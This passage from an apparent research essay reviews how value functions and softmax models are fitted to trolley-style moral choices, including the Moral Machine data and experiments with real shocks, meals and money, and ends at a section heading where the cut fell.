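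The average weight on the worst-off person's pain was 0.95, leaving 0.05 for total pain. Leaving the threshold aside, sparing the worst-off person one second therefore justifies 19 more seconds of total pain, which is a strong priority but not a prohibition. The thresholds varied widely between people and were nearly unrelated to the weights. Participants had no general preference for leaving the default in place. Zoh and colleagues suggest that many earlier refusals to sacrifice someone may have come from concern for the worst-off person rather than from a rule against harming. This can't be right for the standard trolley cases, because somebody dies whatever the agent does, so the worst-off person is equally badly off either way.

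Ugazio, Grueschow and colleagues (2021), in *Neuro-computational foundations of moral preferences*, fitted a price to each person's decisions about killing. They asked 25 students in Zurich whether to take a coma patient off life support and use his organs to save between one and ten others. The patient's criminal record ranged from none to that of a serial killer. The value of saving n people was

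value = n / (1 + K × D)

where D stands for how much the patient deserves to be spared and K is a number estimated for each participant. (Ugazio and colleagues describe D as a rating of how wrong the patient's crimes were, but the formula would then make a serial killer the hardest patient to sacrifice, so the scale presumably runs the other way.) This penalty divides the value of the lives saved instead of subtracting from it.

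The curves fitted well, and Ugazio and colleagues conclude that participants didn't simply act whenever the number of lives exceeded a fixed cut-off. Their data rule out a single cut-off for all patients, but a different cut-off for each patient, such as two lives for a serial killer and eight for an innocent man, could produce much the same curves.

The estimates of K ran from 0.093 to 7.08. If the patient's life counts as one unit and D is 50, the most willing participant would find the options equally good at just under six lives, and the least willing at 355. The experiment stopped at ten lives, so the figure of 355 comes from extending the curve far beyond the data. That student may have been willing to sacrifice the patient for a very large number of lives, or unwilling for any number, and only a scenario with several hundred lives could show which.

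## A penalty for swerving fitted to 15 million Moral Machine choices

Saving the larger group always requires acting in Switch, Loop and Footbridge. In the main part of the Moral Machine website, which asks about self-driving cars, the car sometimes has to swerve to save the larger group and sometimes saves them by staying on course.

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) describes a task in which a car whose brakes have failed will kill one group if it stays on course and another if it swerves. Visitors see a picture of each outcome and click on the one they prefer. Each group has between one and five characters, drawn from a set of 20 that includes a man, a girl, a baby in a stroller, a doctor, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat.

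Each session has 13 dilemmas. Ten compare equally large groups that differ in species, age, sex, fitness or social status, with two for each attribute. In two others, one group has the same characters as the other plus at least one more, and the last dilemma is entirely random. The website also varies which group the car is heading for, whether one group is inside the car, and whether pedestrians are crossing on green, on red or without a signal. It collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

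### A weak preference for staying on course

Awad and colleagues measured the influence of each factor as a difference between two probabilities. The probability of sparing the younger group was 0.49 higher than that of sparing the older one, so visitors spared the younger group in about 75% of these dilemmas. Preferences for humans over pets and for more lives over fewer were also among the strongest. The preference for staying on course over swerving was only 0.06, so visitors kept the car on course in 53% of dilemmas.

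In nearly every dilemma, the two groups differ in some way that people have opinions about, so the car's direction has little influence on the choice. The small penalty for swerving therefore doesn't show that people hardly care whether the car swerves. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that adding dilemmas with similar characters on both sides would make the effect of staying on course larger. They describe this factor as a test of omission bias, a preference for inaction over action, rather than as a moral rule.

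### Weights that differ from person to person

These averages also hide differences between people, so Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, gave each visitor a separate set of weights. Each feature, such as "young", "female" or "doctor", has its own weight, so the value of saving a female doctor includes the weight on "female" plus the weight on "doctor". The softmax rule then turns the difference in value between swerving and staying into the probability of swerving.

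Thirteen answers are too few to estimate 18 weights for one person. Kim and colleagues assumed that each person's weights, wᵢ, come from a bell-shaped distribution around the average weights of that person's group, which might be a country or a culture:

wᵢ ~ Normal(w_g, Σ_g)

Here w_g is the group's average, and Σ_g describes how much its members differ and which weights tend to go together. If people who strongly favour babies usually favour pregnant women too, a person's choice about a baby helps predict their choice about a pregnant woman. Statisticians call this a hierarchical model because it estimates individuals and their group together.

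To test the model, Kim and colleagues used the first eight answers from each of up to 128 visitors to predict their other five. Its predictions improved as the number of visitors grew, and were better than those of a model that gave everyone the same weights and one that treated each visitor separately. The model also fitted the response times of 1,727 Americans, who took longer over dilemmas where the predicted probability of swerving was close to 50%, much as the drift-diffusion model would predict.

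Applied to swerving, this method could help distinguish a population in which everyone is slightly reluctant to swerve from one in which reluctance varies widely. It would be less suited to finding a small minority who never swerve, since a bell-shaped distribution puts most people near the average. *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning* (Wiedeman, Wang and Kruger, 2020) compared the hierarchical model with deep neural networks on simulated visitors. The networks did better when the visitors didn't fit the hierarchical model's assumptions.

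### Three value functions

In *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019; journal version 2020), Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths wanted a single formula for the average Moral Machine visitor that was accurate and easy to interpret. They compared three value functions on the 15,226,477 decisions in which an empty car must kill one of two groups of pedestrians.

The "Utilitarian" model adds up the characters on each side:

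v = u₁l₁ + u₂l₂ + … + u₂₀l₂₀

where lᵢ is the number of characters of type i on that side, such as girls or dogs, and uᵢ is the estimated value of each.

The "Deontological" model takes no account of who the characters are. It has two terms:

v = λ₁f₁ + λ₂f₂

Here f₁ is 1 if saving that side requires the car to swerve, and 0 otherwise. Agrawal and colleagues added this term to capture "a resistance to intervening and thus killing bystanders". f₂ is 1 if the pedestrians on that side are crossing illegally. It reflects the idea that people who knowingly break the law may waive some of their right to protection. If visitors dislike swerving and blame jaywalkers, both λs will be negative.

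The "Hybrid" model adds the two formulas, which gives it 22 weights. All three models use the softmax rule to predict which side people save.

Agrawal and colleagues fitted each model to about 80% of the dilemmas and tested it on the rest. The Deontological model predicted 63.0% of the held-out choices correctly, the Utilitarian model 71.9% and the Hybrid model 75.6%. Random guessing would get half of them right. Adding the swerving and illegal-crossing terms to the Utilitarian model improved its accuracy by 3.7 percentage points.

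### Using a neural network to find what the formula misses

To find out what the Hybrid model was missing, Agrawal and colleagues trained a neural network on the same decisions. The network has over 3,000 adjustable weights and can combine the facts of a dilemma in ways that nobody specified. It did worse than the choice models on small samples but better on large ones, so people's choices must contain patterns that the Hybrid model doesn't capture.

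To find these patterns, Agrawal and colleagues looked at the dilemmas where the Hybrid model was furthest from the network. They didn't look at where it was furthest from the data because there are about 26 million possible dilemmas, even without the random ones, and with so many, the largest discrepancies are often flukes. They call their method scientific regret minimization, because a modeller should regret only the errors that a better model could have avoided.

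Let f be the true share of people who would choose one side of a dilemma, g the choice model's prediction and n the network's. The observed share is y = f + noise, where the noise has variance σ². Writing E for the average over dilemmas, the squared difference between the data and the choice model is

E(y − g)² = E(f − g)² + σ²

and the squared difference between the network and the choice model is

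E(n − g)² = E(f − g)² + 2E[(f − g)(n − f)] + E(n − f)²

Both equations contain the choice model's true error, E(f − g)². The network is the better guide if its errors, which produce the last two terms of the second equation, add less than σ². Those errors shrink as the dataset grows. Nobody knows f, so Agrawal and colleagues assumed the network was good enough once it predicted better than the choice models.

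The largest discrepancy between the Hybrid model and the data shows why this helps. A car is heading for a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, and could swerve into a dog and three cats. According to the data, 99.4% of 649 participants let it kill the humans. In 44 similar dilemmas, only 11.3% to 25.5% did so, and the network predicted 16.8% for this one. Agrawal and colleagues were surely right to ignore this result, but calling it "noise" is misleading. If the true share were 25%, the standard error with 649 independent answers would be under two percentage points, which is far too small to explain the result. It seems more likely that one visitor or an automated script repeated the same answer.

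### A pregnant woman and a cat

The choice model's discrepancies with the network were more informative. One example comes from the earlier conference paper by Agrawal and colleagues, which used 12,478,340 decisions and called the Hybrid model "Expanded". A car is heading for a pregnant woman crossing illegally and could swerve into a cat crossing legally. In the data, 77.9% of people saved the woman. The network predicted 79.7%, but the choice model predicted 41.1%.

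In a dilemma between a pregnant woman and a cat, the choice model subtracted one penalty because the woman was crossing illegally and another because saving her required swerving. Together these outweighed the difference in value between the woman and the cat. The model predicted log-odds of −0.36 for saving the woman, but the log-odds in the data were 1.26. The researchers found the same mistake in other dilemmas with one human and one pet, and concluded that people give humans priority over animals almost regardless of who is crossing legally or where the car is heading. They added a term for choices between humans and animals.

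Choices between old and young people showed a similar pattern. The website's designers had built six comparisons into the dilemmas, including these two, so Agrawal and colleagues added all six as new terms. In later rounds they added comparisons that the designers hadn't set up, such as doctors against other people, and let the effect of each comparison depend on the crossing signals and the car's path.

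The weights of the final model give this calculation for the woman and the cat:

| Term | Effect on the log-odds of saving the woman |
|---|---|
| Value of a pregnant woman (0.502) minus a cat (0.285) | +0.217 |
| She is crossing illegally and the cat legally | −1.115 |
| Saving her requires swerving | −0.427 |
| Humans against animals | +1.034 |
| The car is heading for the humans | +0.828 |
| The humans are crossing illegally | +0.313 |
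| The car is heading for humans who are crossing illegally | +0.189 |
| Total | +1.039 |

Log-odds of 1.039 mean a probability of 74%, much closer to the data. Without the last four terms, the total would be −1.325 and the probability 21%.

The table shows how accuracy improved over the four rounds.

| Model | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Hybrid | 75.6% |
| With the six built-in comparisons | 76.0% |
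| With additional comparisons | 76.4% |
| With two-way combinations | 76.4% |
| With three-way combinations | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |
| Ceiling | 80.4% |

No model could reach 100% accuracy, because people disagree. If 90% of people swerve in some dilemma, the best possible prediction is right 90% of the time. Agrawal and colleagues calculated the ceiling of 80.4% by predicting the majority choice in each dilemma. This ceiling is somewhat too high, because they used the same answers to make the predictions and to check them. For example, a dilemma that only one person answered would count as perfectly predictable.

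The final model therefore matches the network and can still be written as a formula. But it has more than 200 weights, and the rounds of revision raised accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points. A more conventional method started with 1,562 features and repeatedly dropped the insignificant ones. It did slightly worse, reaching 75.8% accuracy with the remaining 181.

Someone still had to look through the discrepancies and decide what they had in common. *Automated scientific minimization of regret* (2025) describes a way to automate core parts of this process.

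### Three experiments

Searching a large dataset can turn up patterns that arose by chance, so Agrawal and colleagues tested three of their discoveries in preregistered experiments. They recruited 2,086 people online, and each person answered 28 dilemmas.

In the first experiment, participants chose whether to save a human or a dog. They saved a criminal 9 to 24 percentage points less often than a homeless man, an old man or an ordinary adult man. All 18 comparisons were statistically significant. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that people partly exclude criminals from the protection they give to other humans.

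The second prediction was about children who cross illegally. In the website's data, visitors were more lenient toward these children if no adult was with them. Agrawal and colleagues expected a difference in four of the experiment's comparisons, found a significant one in three, and report this as a confirmation. However, their table of results shows differences in the wrong direction. For example, when the car was heading for a boy crossing illegally, participants saved him 64% of the time if he was alone and 71% if he was with an adult. Either the table's two columns are swapped or the experiment contradicts the prediction.

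In the third experiment, when the car was heading for a man and could swerve into a woman, participants saved the man 14% of the time if there was no crossing signal, compared with an average of 25% across legal and illegal crossing. When the car was heading for the woman, the figure without a signal was close to the average for legal and illegal crossing. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people use the man's position in front of the car as an excuse for letting him die. If so, some of the apparent reluctance to swerve is a preference about whom to save.

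The softmax rule explains part of this result without appealing to excuses. The same change in value raises a probability of 14% more than it lowers it, because there is little room below 14%. Moving the log-odds up and down by 1.115, the final model's main weight for the crossing signal, gives probabilities of 33% and 5%, which average 19%. The curve alone therefore accounts for about five of the eleven percentage points. It also predicts almost no difference when the starting point is close to 50%, as it was for the woman.

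### What the penalty is worth in lives

In the final model, the weight on the car's side is −0.427 and the value of a man is 0.339. The ratio of their sizes suggests that people would swerve only to save at least 1.3 more men than they kill. The comparison model with 181 features gives −0.274 and 0.692, a ratio of 0.4. We have to know what these numbers measure before we can treat either ratio as a threshold for swerving.

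The website's data record each outcome separately. According to the codebook in *Data and code on the Moral Machine experiment on large language models* (2023), which uses the same column names, "Intervention" is 1 if the characters die when the car swerves and 0 if they die when it stays. Agrawal and colleagues combined the two outcomes into a single variable for the car's side but don't say which values it takes. A weight of −0.427 makes twice as much difference between the two lanes if the variable runs from −1 to 1 as it does if it runs from 0 to 1.

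The published predictions show that the variable is 1 when the car is heading for the side in question. In the dilemma that supposedly led 99.4% of people to kill the humans, the four humans have a total value of 1.516 and the dog and three cats have 1.188, a difference of 0.328. Adding 1.034 for humans against animals, 0.828 because the car is heading for the humans and −0.427 for the car's side gives 1.763. This implies a 14.6% chance of killing the humans, close to the 14.7% the paper reports.

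When the car is heading for the other side, a value of −1 fits visitors' choices. If the choice is between a man and a dog and the car is heading for the dog, −1 gives an 84% chance of saving the man, whereas 0 would give about 74%, and 83% of visitors saved him. So the weight of −0.427 works like the penalty in the value function, which subtracts 0.427 from the side that the car can save only by swerving.

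We can't interpret the penalty for swerving on its own, because other terms in the final model also depend on where the car is heading. The same goes for the characters' values. The model gives a dog a value of 0.333, almost as high as a man's, because the term for humans against animals now accounts for most of the difference between them.

Suppose that there is one man in one lane and two in the other, with no crossing signals. The model has a term for more lives against fewer (0.800), one for a car heading for the larger group (0.498) and one for a car heading for the smaller group (−0.302). If the car is heading for the two men, the log-odds of saving them are

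0.339 + 0.800 + 0.498 − 0.427 = 1.210

If it is heading for the one man, the last two terms change sign, because the car is now on the other side:

0.339 + 0.800 + 0.302 + 0.427 = 1.868

The swerving penalty counts against saving the two men in the first case and in favour of saving them in the second, so it is half the difference between the cases, or 0.33. The average of the two cases, 1.54, is the value of saving two men rather than one. The penalty is therefore about a fifth of the value of saving the first extra man. Each further man adds only 0.339, which is about the size of the penalty.

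The next table shows what each reading predicts when the car must swerve to save the larger group. The table assumes that the comparison model codes the car's side the same way, which is likely because that model started from the same features.

| Weights used | Penalty divided by value of first extra man | Would swerve to save one extra man | Would swerve to save four extra men |
|---|---|---|---|
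| Final model, car side and man only | 1.3 | 48% | 72% |
| Final model, all relevant terms | 0.2 | 77% | 90% |
| Comparison model | 0.4 | 60% | 92% |

The ratio of 1.3 is therefore seriously misleading for dilemmas that test whether numbers matter. At best, it applies to mixed groups where none of the special comparisons is relevant. The last column describes a case much like Switch, with five people in the car's path and one in the other lane. The two complete models give almost the same result for this case, although one implies a penalty for swerving twice as large as the other's.

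The penalty also varies with the kind of choice. The percentages below come from the website's data for pairs of single characters without a crossing signal. The penalty is again half the difference in log-odds.

| Whom people saved | If it required swerving | If it required staying | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man rather than a dog | 79% | 83% | 0.13 |
| A girl rather than an old woman | 84% | 93% | 0.46 |
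| A woman rather than a man | 51% | 81% | 0.70 |
| A male athlete rather than a large man | 45% | 82% | 0.86 |

Swerving mattered most in the two choices where people had the least reason to prefer one side. Visitors let the car stay on course in 65% of choices between a woman and a man, compared with 53% across the whole website. The conference paper had already recommended letting the penalty vary with the type of dilemma, because a single penalty was too crude. No single number from these models can therefore serve as a general penalty for intervening, let alone for killing a bystander.

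### Whether the penalty is deontological

The label "Utilitarian" is doubtful. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019) point out in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* that fitted utilities measure people's preferences, which may reflect prejudice rather than anyone's well-being. The comparison model assigns a utility of 0.428 to a large man and 0.768 to a male athlete, but few utilitarians would think the athlete has nearly twice as much to lose.

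In the conference paper, a model that gave every character the same value, including the cats, predicted only 57.1% of choices. With one value for humans and another for animals, accuracy rose to 63.0%, and with a separate value for each character it rose to 73.2%. Much of the "Utilitarian" model's success therefore comes from ranking some people above others. (Counting can't do well on this website in any case, because most dilemmas have equally large groups.)

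The label "Deontological" has more serious problems. The Hybrid model's gain of 3.7 percentage points comes from two terms, and Agrawal and colleagues don't report how much the swerving term would have contributed alone. In both later models, the weight on the crossing signal is more than twice the weight on the car's side, which suggests that blame for jaywalking accounts for more of the gain than the penalty for swerving. A deontologist could accept giving jaywalkers less protection because they waive some of their rights, but a utilitarian could also support it to discourage jaywalking.

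Agrawal and colleagues also describe the six comparisons between groups as deontological principles. Giving humans priority over animals might be one, but a utilitarian would usually save the human too. Deontologists generally don't defend preferring fit people to fat ones, or executives to the homeless, and many would say that equal respect for persons forbids it. Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving said in 2017 that cars must not distinguish between people by personal features such as age.

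Visitors may not accept some of these preferences as rules. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argue that visitors appear to want to treat people unequally because the website forces them to choose between two groups. When studies offer equal treatment as a third option, many people choose it. This is a good reason not to read the comparisons as principles. It affects the swerving term less, although a visitor who wanted to treat everyone equally might have let the car stay on course because the website offered no better way to express this.

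A penalty for swerving doesn't match what most deontologists say. Like diverting the trolley in Switch, swerving redirects an existing threat and uses nobody as a means, which most deontologists permit. If a car that stays on course kills the people ahead of it, as Foot's trolley driver would, then both options are killings, and Foot's account even favours swerving when that kills fewer people.

Agrawal and colleagues have some good replies. They use "deontological" for anything that affects a choice apart from the summed value of the characters, and their predictions would be the same under another name. The conference paper ties the swerving term to the distinction between doing and allowing harm, which most opponents of consequentialism do accept. Some deontologists also forbid diverting the trolley in Switch, as Thomson did in 2008, at least for a bystander. And the term for humans against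 animals is the same size whether there is one human or five, which looks more like a rule than like a sum. (It could also mean that people care less about each additional life.)

The choices between a man and a dog offer further support for the view that the penalty for swerving reflects a rule against killing people, rather than a reluctance to swerve at all. In the choices between a woman and a man, the penalty was 0.70. Under a rule against killing people, it should apply when swerving would kill the man but not when it would kill only the dog, so the log-odds of saving the man should differ by 0.70 depending on which lane he was in. If people were reluctant to swerve at all, the penalty would apply in both cases, and the difference should be about twice as large, at 1.41. The actual difference is 0.26, which is closer to the first prediction but much smaller than either. Careless answers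 could have reduced it, but they didn't prevent a difference of 0.93 in the choices between a girl and an old woman, where people's preferences were even stronger.

An empty second lane, like the empty side track in Switch, would be a better test. The website never shows one, because each group has at least one member. The three later experiments included five dilemmas in which participants could save everyone, but the researchers used them only to exclude people who had killed everyone more than once.

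## Whether people act as they say when the electric shocks are real

Visitors to the Moral Machine website knew that nobody would die. Most of the other choices used to fit these value functions were hypothetical too, so the weights may describe how people answer questions rather than what they would do. Researchers can't test this with real deaths, but a few have tested it with smaller harms.

### Five mice or one

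For *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) brought students at Ghent University one at a time into a room with two cages, one holding five mice and the other holding one, both wired to an electroshock machine. An experimenter explained that when a 20-second timer ran out, the five mice would get a very painful but non-lethal shock, unless the student pressed a button to send the current to the single mouse. The experimenter then started the timer and stayed in the room. The machine never delivered a shock, but the students learned this only afterwards.

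Of the 192 students who faced this choice, 16% did not press the button. Another 83 students read a description of the same set-up, and 34% of them said they would not press it. The log-odds of pressing were about 1.7 in the real version and 0.7 in the imagined one. A modeller who relied on the imagined choices would underestimate the real log-odds by about 1, which is more than any of the swerving penalties in the Moral Machine choices between single characters.

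Both groups had also rated how appropriate the sacrifice was in ten hypothetical dilemmas. Among students who only imagined the mice, the odds of saying they would press the button were 2.14 times as high for each one-unit rise in approval of sacrifices. For the real button, the odds of pressing were 1.35 times as high, but this association was not statistically significant. Psychopathic traits, empathy and a liking for hard thinking did not predict the real choice either. However, students facing the real choice who approved more of sacrifices pressed sooner, doubted their decision less and felt less uncomfortable.

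Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets conclude that the students who pressed did so out of concern for the greater good, not callousness. They also see a problem for the dual-process theory, which predicts more refusals with real mice than with imagined ones because real mice should arouse more emotion. But Colman, Gold and Pulford (2019), in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, suggest that people may be bad at predicting how a choice will feel. They point to a similar result in *What we say and what we do*, by FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012), where people said they would give up more money to spare someone mild shocks than they gave up when the shocks were real. People in that experiment did more harm for selfish reasons when the choice was real, so a rise in harmful choices isn't in itself a sign of concern for others.

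Twelve students were certain that no shock would come, and on average students put the chance of no shock at 55%. Leaving out the sceptics did not change the results. Doubt also explains the shift poorly. If students had discounted both the pain and their own part in causing it, the softmax rule would predict choices closer to 50%, not further away.

### What the critics found in the same data

The claim that hypothetical answers don't predict behaviour drew more criticism than the difference in refusals. Evans and Brandt (2019) pointed out that a significant association in one group and a non-significant one in the other don't show that the two associations differ. When they tested the difference directly, it was not significant (p = 0.32). They also calculated that the study had only a 46% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference.

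In their reply, Bostyn and Roets (2019) accept that the comparison is inconclusive. They defend the result for the real mice on its own, saying that the study had at least a 97% chance of detecting an association as strong as the one in the imagined version, which had an odds ratio of 2.14. The 97% figure looks much too high. The published estimate for the real version implies a 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio of about 0.7 to 2.7, which includes both 1 (no association) and 2.14. With an estimate this imprecise, the chance of detecting such an association is only a little better than even.

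Plunkett and Greene (2019) object to how the study measured hypothetical preferences. Students had rated the sacrifice and the refusal separately in each dilemma, and the main analysis treated the two ratings as separate predictors. Plunkett and Greene used the difference between the two, since a real choice depends on which option a person prefers. This difference predicted the real choice with an odds ratio of 1.56 and a p-value of 0.077. The Bayes factor in favour of no association fell from 5.6 in the original analysis to 0.95, which favours neither side.

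Bostyn and Roets answer that subtracting the ratings discards information and assumes that both ratings matter equally. This is a fair statistical point, but if one reasonable analysis gives moderate evidence for no association and another gives no such evidence, the evidence for no association is fragile. The timing of the questions may also have exaggerated the contrast between the groups. Students who imagined the mice did so straight after rating the ten dilemmas, while the others faced the real mice one to two weeks later. Some of the stronger association in the first group could come from people staying consistent within a session.

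Plunkett and Greene also object, more broadly, that trolley cases are not meant to predict what each person will do. In their view, the cases are useful because the same person reacts differently to Switch and Footbridge, which can reveal separate processes in one mind. They compare criticising the cases for failing to predict behaviour to criticising a visual illusion for failing to measure eyesight. Białek, Turpin and Fugelsang (2019) add that few people ever face such a choice, but everyone judges those who do.

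These replies defend research into why pushing seems worse than throwing a switch, but they don't support using a fitted value function to forecast behaviour, because a forecast has to get the percentages right.

### Children's meals and dollar bonuses

The Ghent students sacrificed more readily when the choice was real, but the opposite can happen. Colman and colleagues had earlier run an experiment with real meals. They told British and Chinese participants that five children in a Ugandan orphanage would each lose a meal unless the participant clicked a switch, which would make one other child lose a meal instead. The table compares the two experiments, with log-odds calculated from the published percentages.

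| Harm and participants | Would sacrifice the one | Did sacrifice the one | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shocks to mice, Belgian students | 66% | 84% | +1.0 |
| Lost meals, British | 91% | 80% | −0.9 |
| Lost meals, Chinese | 73% | 49% | −1.0 |

The changes are almost equal in size but opposite in direction. Bostyn and Roets stress that the children would lose, weeks later and on another continent, a benefit the experiment had provided, while the mice were about to suffer in front of the participant. These differences might well matter, but they don't explain why people should be *more* reluctant to redirect the loss of a real meal than of an imaginary one. Until someone explains that, a modeller can't correct hypothetical choices by adding a constant.

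Colman and colleagues also object that the mouse experiment compared what people judged morally appropriate in the ten dilemmas with what they did when given the button. A fair test of whether people act on their judgments would have them judge the mouse case itself. In another experiment with the orphanage meals, Colman and colleagues collected both judgments and actions. Some participants could save five meals by clicking a switch, and others by dragging a photo of the single child into the path of the threat, as in Footbridge. Significantly fewer people thought dragging the photo was permissible than clicking the switch, but the difference in how many people did each was not significant. Judgments of what was right still predicted actions.

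Colman and colleagues also object to the use of deception. They argue that participants who know psychologists sometimes lie may not believe what they are told, and that experimental economists prohibit deception partly for this reason. Bostyn and Roets reply that the set-up needs to be believable only when people choose. Actually shocking the mice after the 20 seconds would not have changed how believable it was at that point.

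Researchers can avoid deception entirely by using money. In *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, Dickinson (2026) replaced the people on the tracks with other participants' one-dollar bonuses. Each of the 301 participants answered 15 versions of the dilemma, with zero, one, three or five bonuses on each track. They knew that one version, chosen at random, could decide who got paid. All had answered hypothetical trolley dilemmas four to five years earlier.

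The old answers still helped predict what people did. People who had consistently minimised deaths were 13 percentage points more likely to minimise lost bonuses in every version where the numbers differed. In the versions where somebody would lose a bonus whether or not the lever was pulled, the gap was only seven points and not significant by the usual two-sided test. These versions most resemble Switch, so the result is weaker support for trolley dilemmas than the 13-point gap suggests. Dickinson also describes the results from mice as mixed, citing a 2025 replication by Bostyn's group as well as Plunkett and Greene's criticism.

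When the stakes were one-dollar bonuses, hardly anyone refused to sacrifice some to save more. Only 2.6% of participants with stronger "dark" traits, such as psychopathy and sadism, and 6.8% of the rest ever left the lever alone when pulling it would have saved more bonuses. People did show some preference for leaving things as they were, since an extra bonus on the side track discouraged them from pulling the lever more than an extra bonus on the main track encouraged them. Either there is almost no constraint against costing a stranger a dollar, or it is too weak to outweigh even one more dollar lost by somebody else.

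### Acting in virtual reality

Virtual reality lets people act out a killing without hurting anyone. Pucci and Gagliardi (2025), in *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality*, review 29 papers on the subject. The table shows the sacrificial choices in several experiments they describe. The last column is calculated from the percentages.

| Case and number of participants | Virtual reality | Text or survey | Difference in log-odds |
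|---|---|---|---|
| Switch, 40 | 95% | 76% | 1.8 |
| Switch, 60 | 82% | 77% | 0.3 |
| Footbridge, 40 | 70% | 20% | 2.2 |
| Footbridge, 62 | 63% | 10% | 2.7 |
| Footbridge, 40 | 54% | 41% | 0.5 |
| Footbridge, 107 | 43% | 31% | 0.5 |

People sacrificed more in virtual reality in every experiment, as they did with the real mice. The two largest differences are hard to interpret because those experiments changed both the medium and the question: they compared what people did in virtual reality with what they judged acceptable in a survey. The difference was much smaller in the experiment with 107 people, which compared virtual reality with a text version of the dilemma.

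Virtual reality makes a scene more vivid, but participants still know that the victims don't exist. The evidence on how emotion relates to people's choices is inconsistent. In one experiment with 293 people, those who were more physically aroused sacrificed less often, while in the first experiment in the table they sacrificed more often. Being able to feel the man they pushed made little difference, as 56% of people with this physical feedback pushed him, compared with 63% of those without it.

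A driving simulation shows another way behaviour can mislead. Thirty-two drivers had two seconds, in poor visibility, to avoid hitting five pedestrians. 43% swerved when the other lane had one pedestrian in it, and only 62.5% did when it was empty. With about 16 drivers in each condition, that is a difference of about three people. No moral constraint forbids swerving into an empty lane, and eye-tracking showed that the drivers had hardly looked to the side. A modeller who fitted a value function to the first condition alone would mistake slow reactions for a resistance to killing bystanders.

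### Shocking one person to spare two

*Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, by Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues (2025), comes closer to the original problem by using human victims and real pain. Across two studies, 794 participants entered a laboratory where three people sat with electrodes on their wrists. Two of them were about to receive a painful but safe shock, and the participant could redirect it to the third. All three were working with the researchers, but the shocks were real.

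Bostyn writes in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*, an article for *Psyche*, that redirecting the shock could require the participant to walk up to the third person, look them in the eye and press a button on their shoulder. Two weeks earlier, participants had answered a set of hypothetical dilemmas, including a standard trolley case and one about bombing a terrorist hideout near a kindergarten.

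This time the hypothetical answers did predict behaviour. The research paper calls the association moderate, and Bostyn's article calls it "only very modest". Either description is compatible with the mouse experiment, whose confidence interval included a sizeable association. Someone's trolley answers therefore seem to give some indication of what they will do, but not enough to predict an individual's choice with any confidence.

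In the first study, participants acted either close to the third person or from a distance, which had no significant effect on their choices. The second varied the sex of the people who might be shocked, which also had no significant effect. PsyPost's *Physical distance shapes moral choices in sacrificial dilemmas* (2026) describes research by Alfeo, Curci and Lanciano in which distance did affect choices, but their dilemmas were hypothetical. The lack of an effect with real shocks doesn't contradict the experiments on personal force, because pressing a button on someone's shoulder involves touching them but not using muscular force to hurt them.

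Participants then watched the shocks and faced the same choice again, with the same three people in the same seats. About a third switched, mostly to spread the pain more evenly. One explained, "I consciously decided to do the opposite of what I had done before." *Beyond Hypotheticals* (Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports that 35% of 438 participants switched.

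Bostyn writes that knowing someone's first choice did not help predict their second. This can be true even though two-thirds of people made the same choice both times, if one option was much more popular than the other. If a share p of people choose the popular option in each round and the two choices are independent, the share who switch is 2p(1 − p), which equals one third when p is about 79%.

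### Adding the first round to the value function

A value function that subtracts a fixed amount for each victim and a penalty for intervening gives the same result in both rounds, because neither the number of victims nor the need to act has changed. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each shock counts −3 and redirecting counts −1. Doing nothing is then worth −6 and redirecting −4, so d = 2 and the softmax rule predicts that 88% of people will redirect the shock, whatever happened before.

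One could add a term for past harm, so that a shock counts as one unit worse for each shock that person has already had. If the participant redirected the shock the first time, shocking the third person again counts as −4 instead of −3, and d falls to 1. If the participant did nothing, the two people in the pair have each had a shock, so doing nothing again counts as −8, and d rises to 4.

Alternatively, one could add a fairness term that subtracts half a unit for each shock of difference between the most-shocked and least-shocked person. In the first round, the difference is one shock whichever option is chosen, so the term cancels out. In the second round, making the opposite choice leaves everyone with one shock, while repeating the first choice leaves a difference of two shocks and subtracts one unit. This makes d equal to 1 after redirecting in the first round and 3 after doing nothing.

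| Chance of redirecting | Victims and penalty only | With past harm | With fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Second round, after redirecting | 88% | 73% | 73% |
| Second round, after doing nothing | 88% | 98% | 95% |
| Share who switch overall | 21% | 35% | 35% |

Even the simplest model predicts some switching, because softmax choices are noisy. With d at about 1.3, it would predict that a third of people switch, so the number of switchers alone isn't enough to show that the model is missing something. The participants' explanations are better evidence, since many mentioned fairness across the two rounds.

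There is also an indirect argument that people may have wanted to spread the harm. People differed in how ready they were to redirect a shock, and their earlier answers predicted this to some extent. If such differences last, a person's first choice should help predict the second. If it didn't help at all, something must have pushed people away from repeating their first choice, and a wish to spread the harm would have that effect.

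The two added terms have different moral meanings. A utilitarian could accept the term for past harm if a second shock really is worse for the person who gets it, perhaps because they now dread it. The fairness term depends on how pain is distributed, even when the total is the same. To tell them apart, a researcher could run a round in which all three people had already had one shock. Under the past-harm term, each further shock would count as 4, so d would rise to 3, whereas under the fairness term d would stay at 2.

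Some participants felt sorry for the person sitting alone because they thought pain is easier to bear in company. This could distort the estimate of the intervention penalty. If a shared shock counts −2.5 instead of −3, doing nothing is worth −5, and d in the first round falls from 2 to 1, just as if the penalty had doubled. The researchers could separate the two effects by seating everyone alone. Other participants did seem to have something like an intervention penalty, since they preferred to leave the outcome to fate rather than be responsible for choosing a victim.

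Fairness can matter in hypothetical dilemmas too. In *Is It Fair to Kill One to Save Five?*, Conway, Dawtry and colleagues (2024) varied whether the person to be sacrificed was guilty or innocent, and found that this affected people's responses. A value function that only counts victims leaves out their past conduct and suffering.

### How far a shock can stand in for a killing

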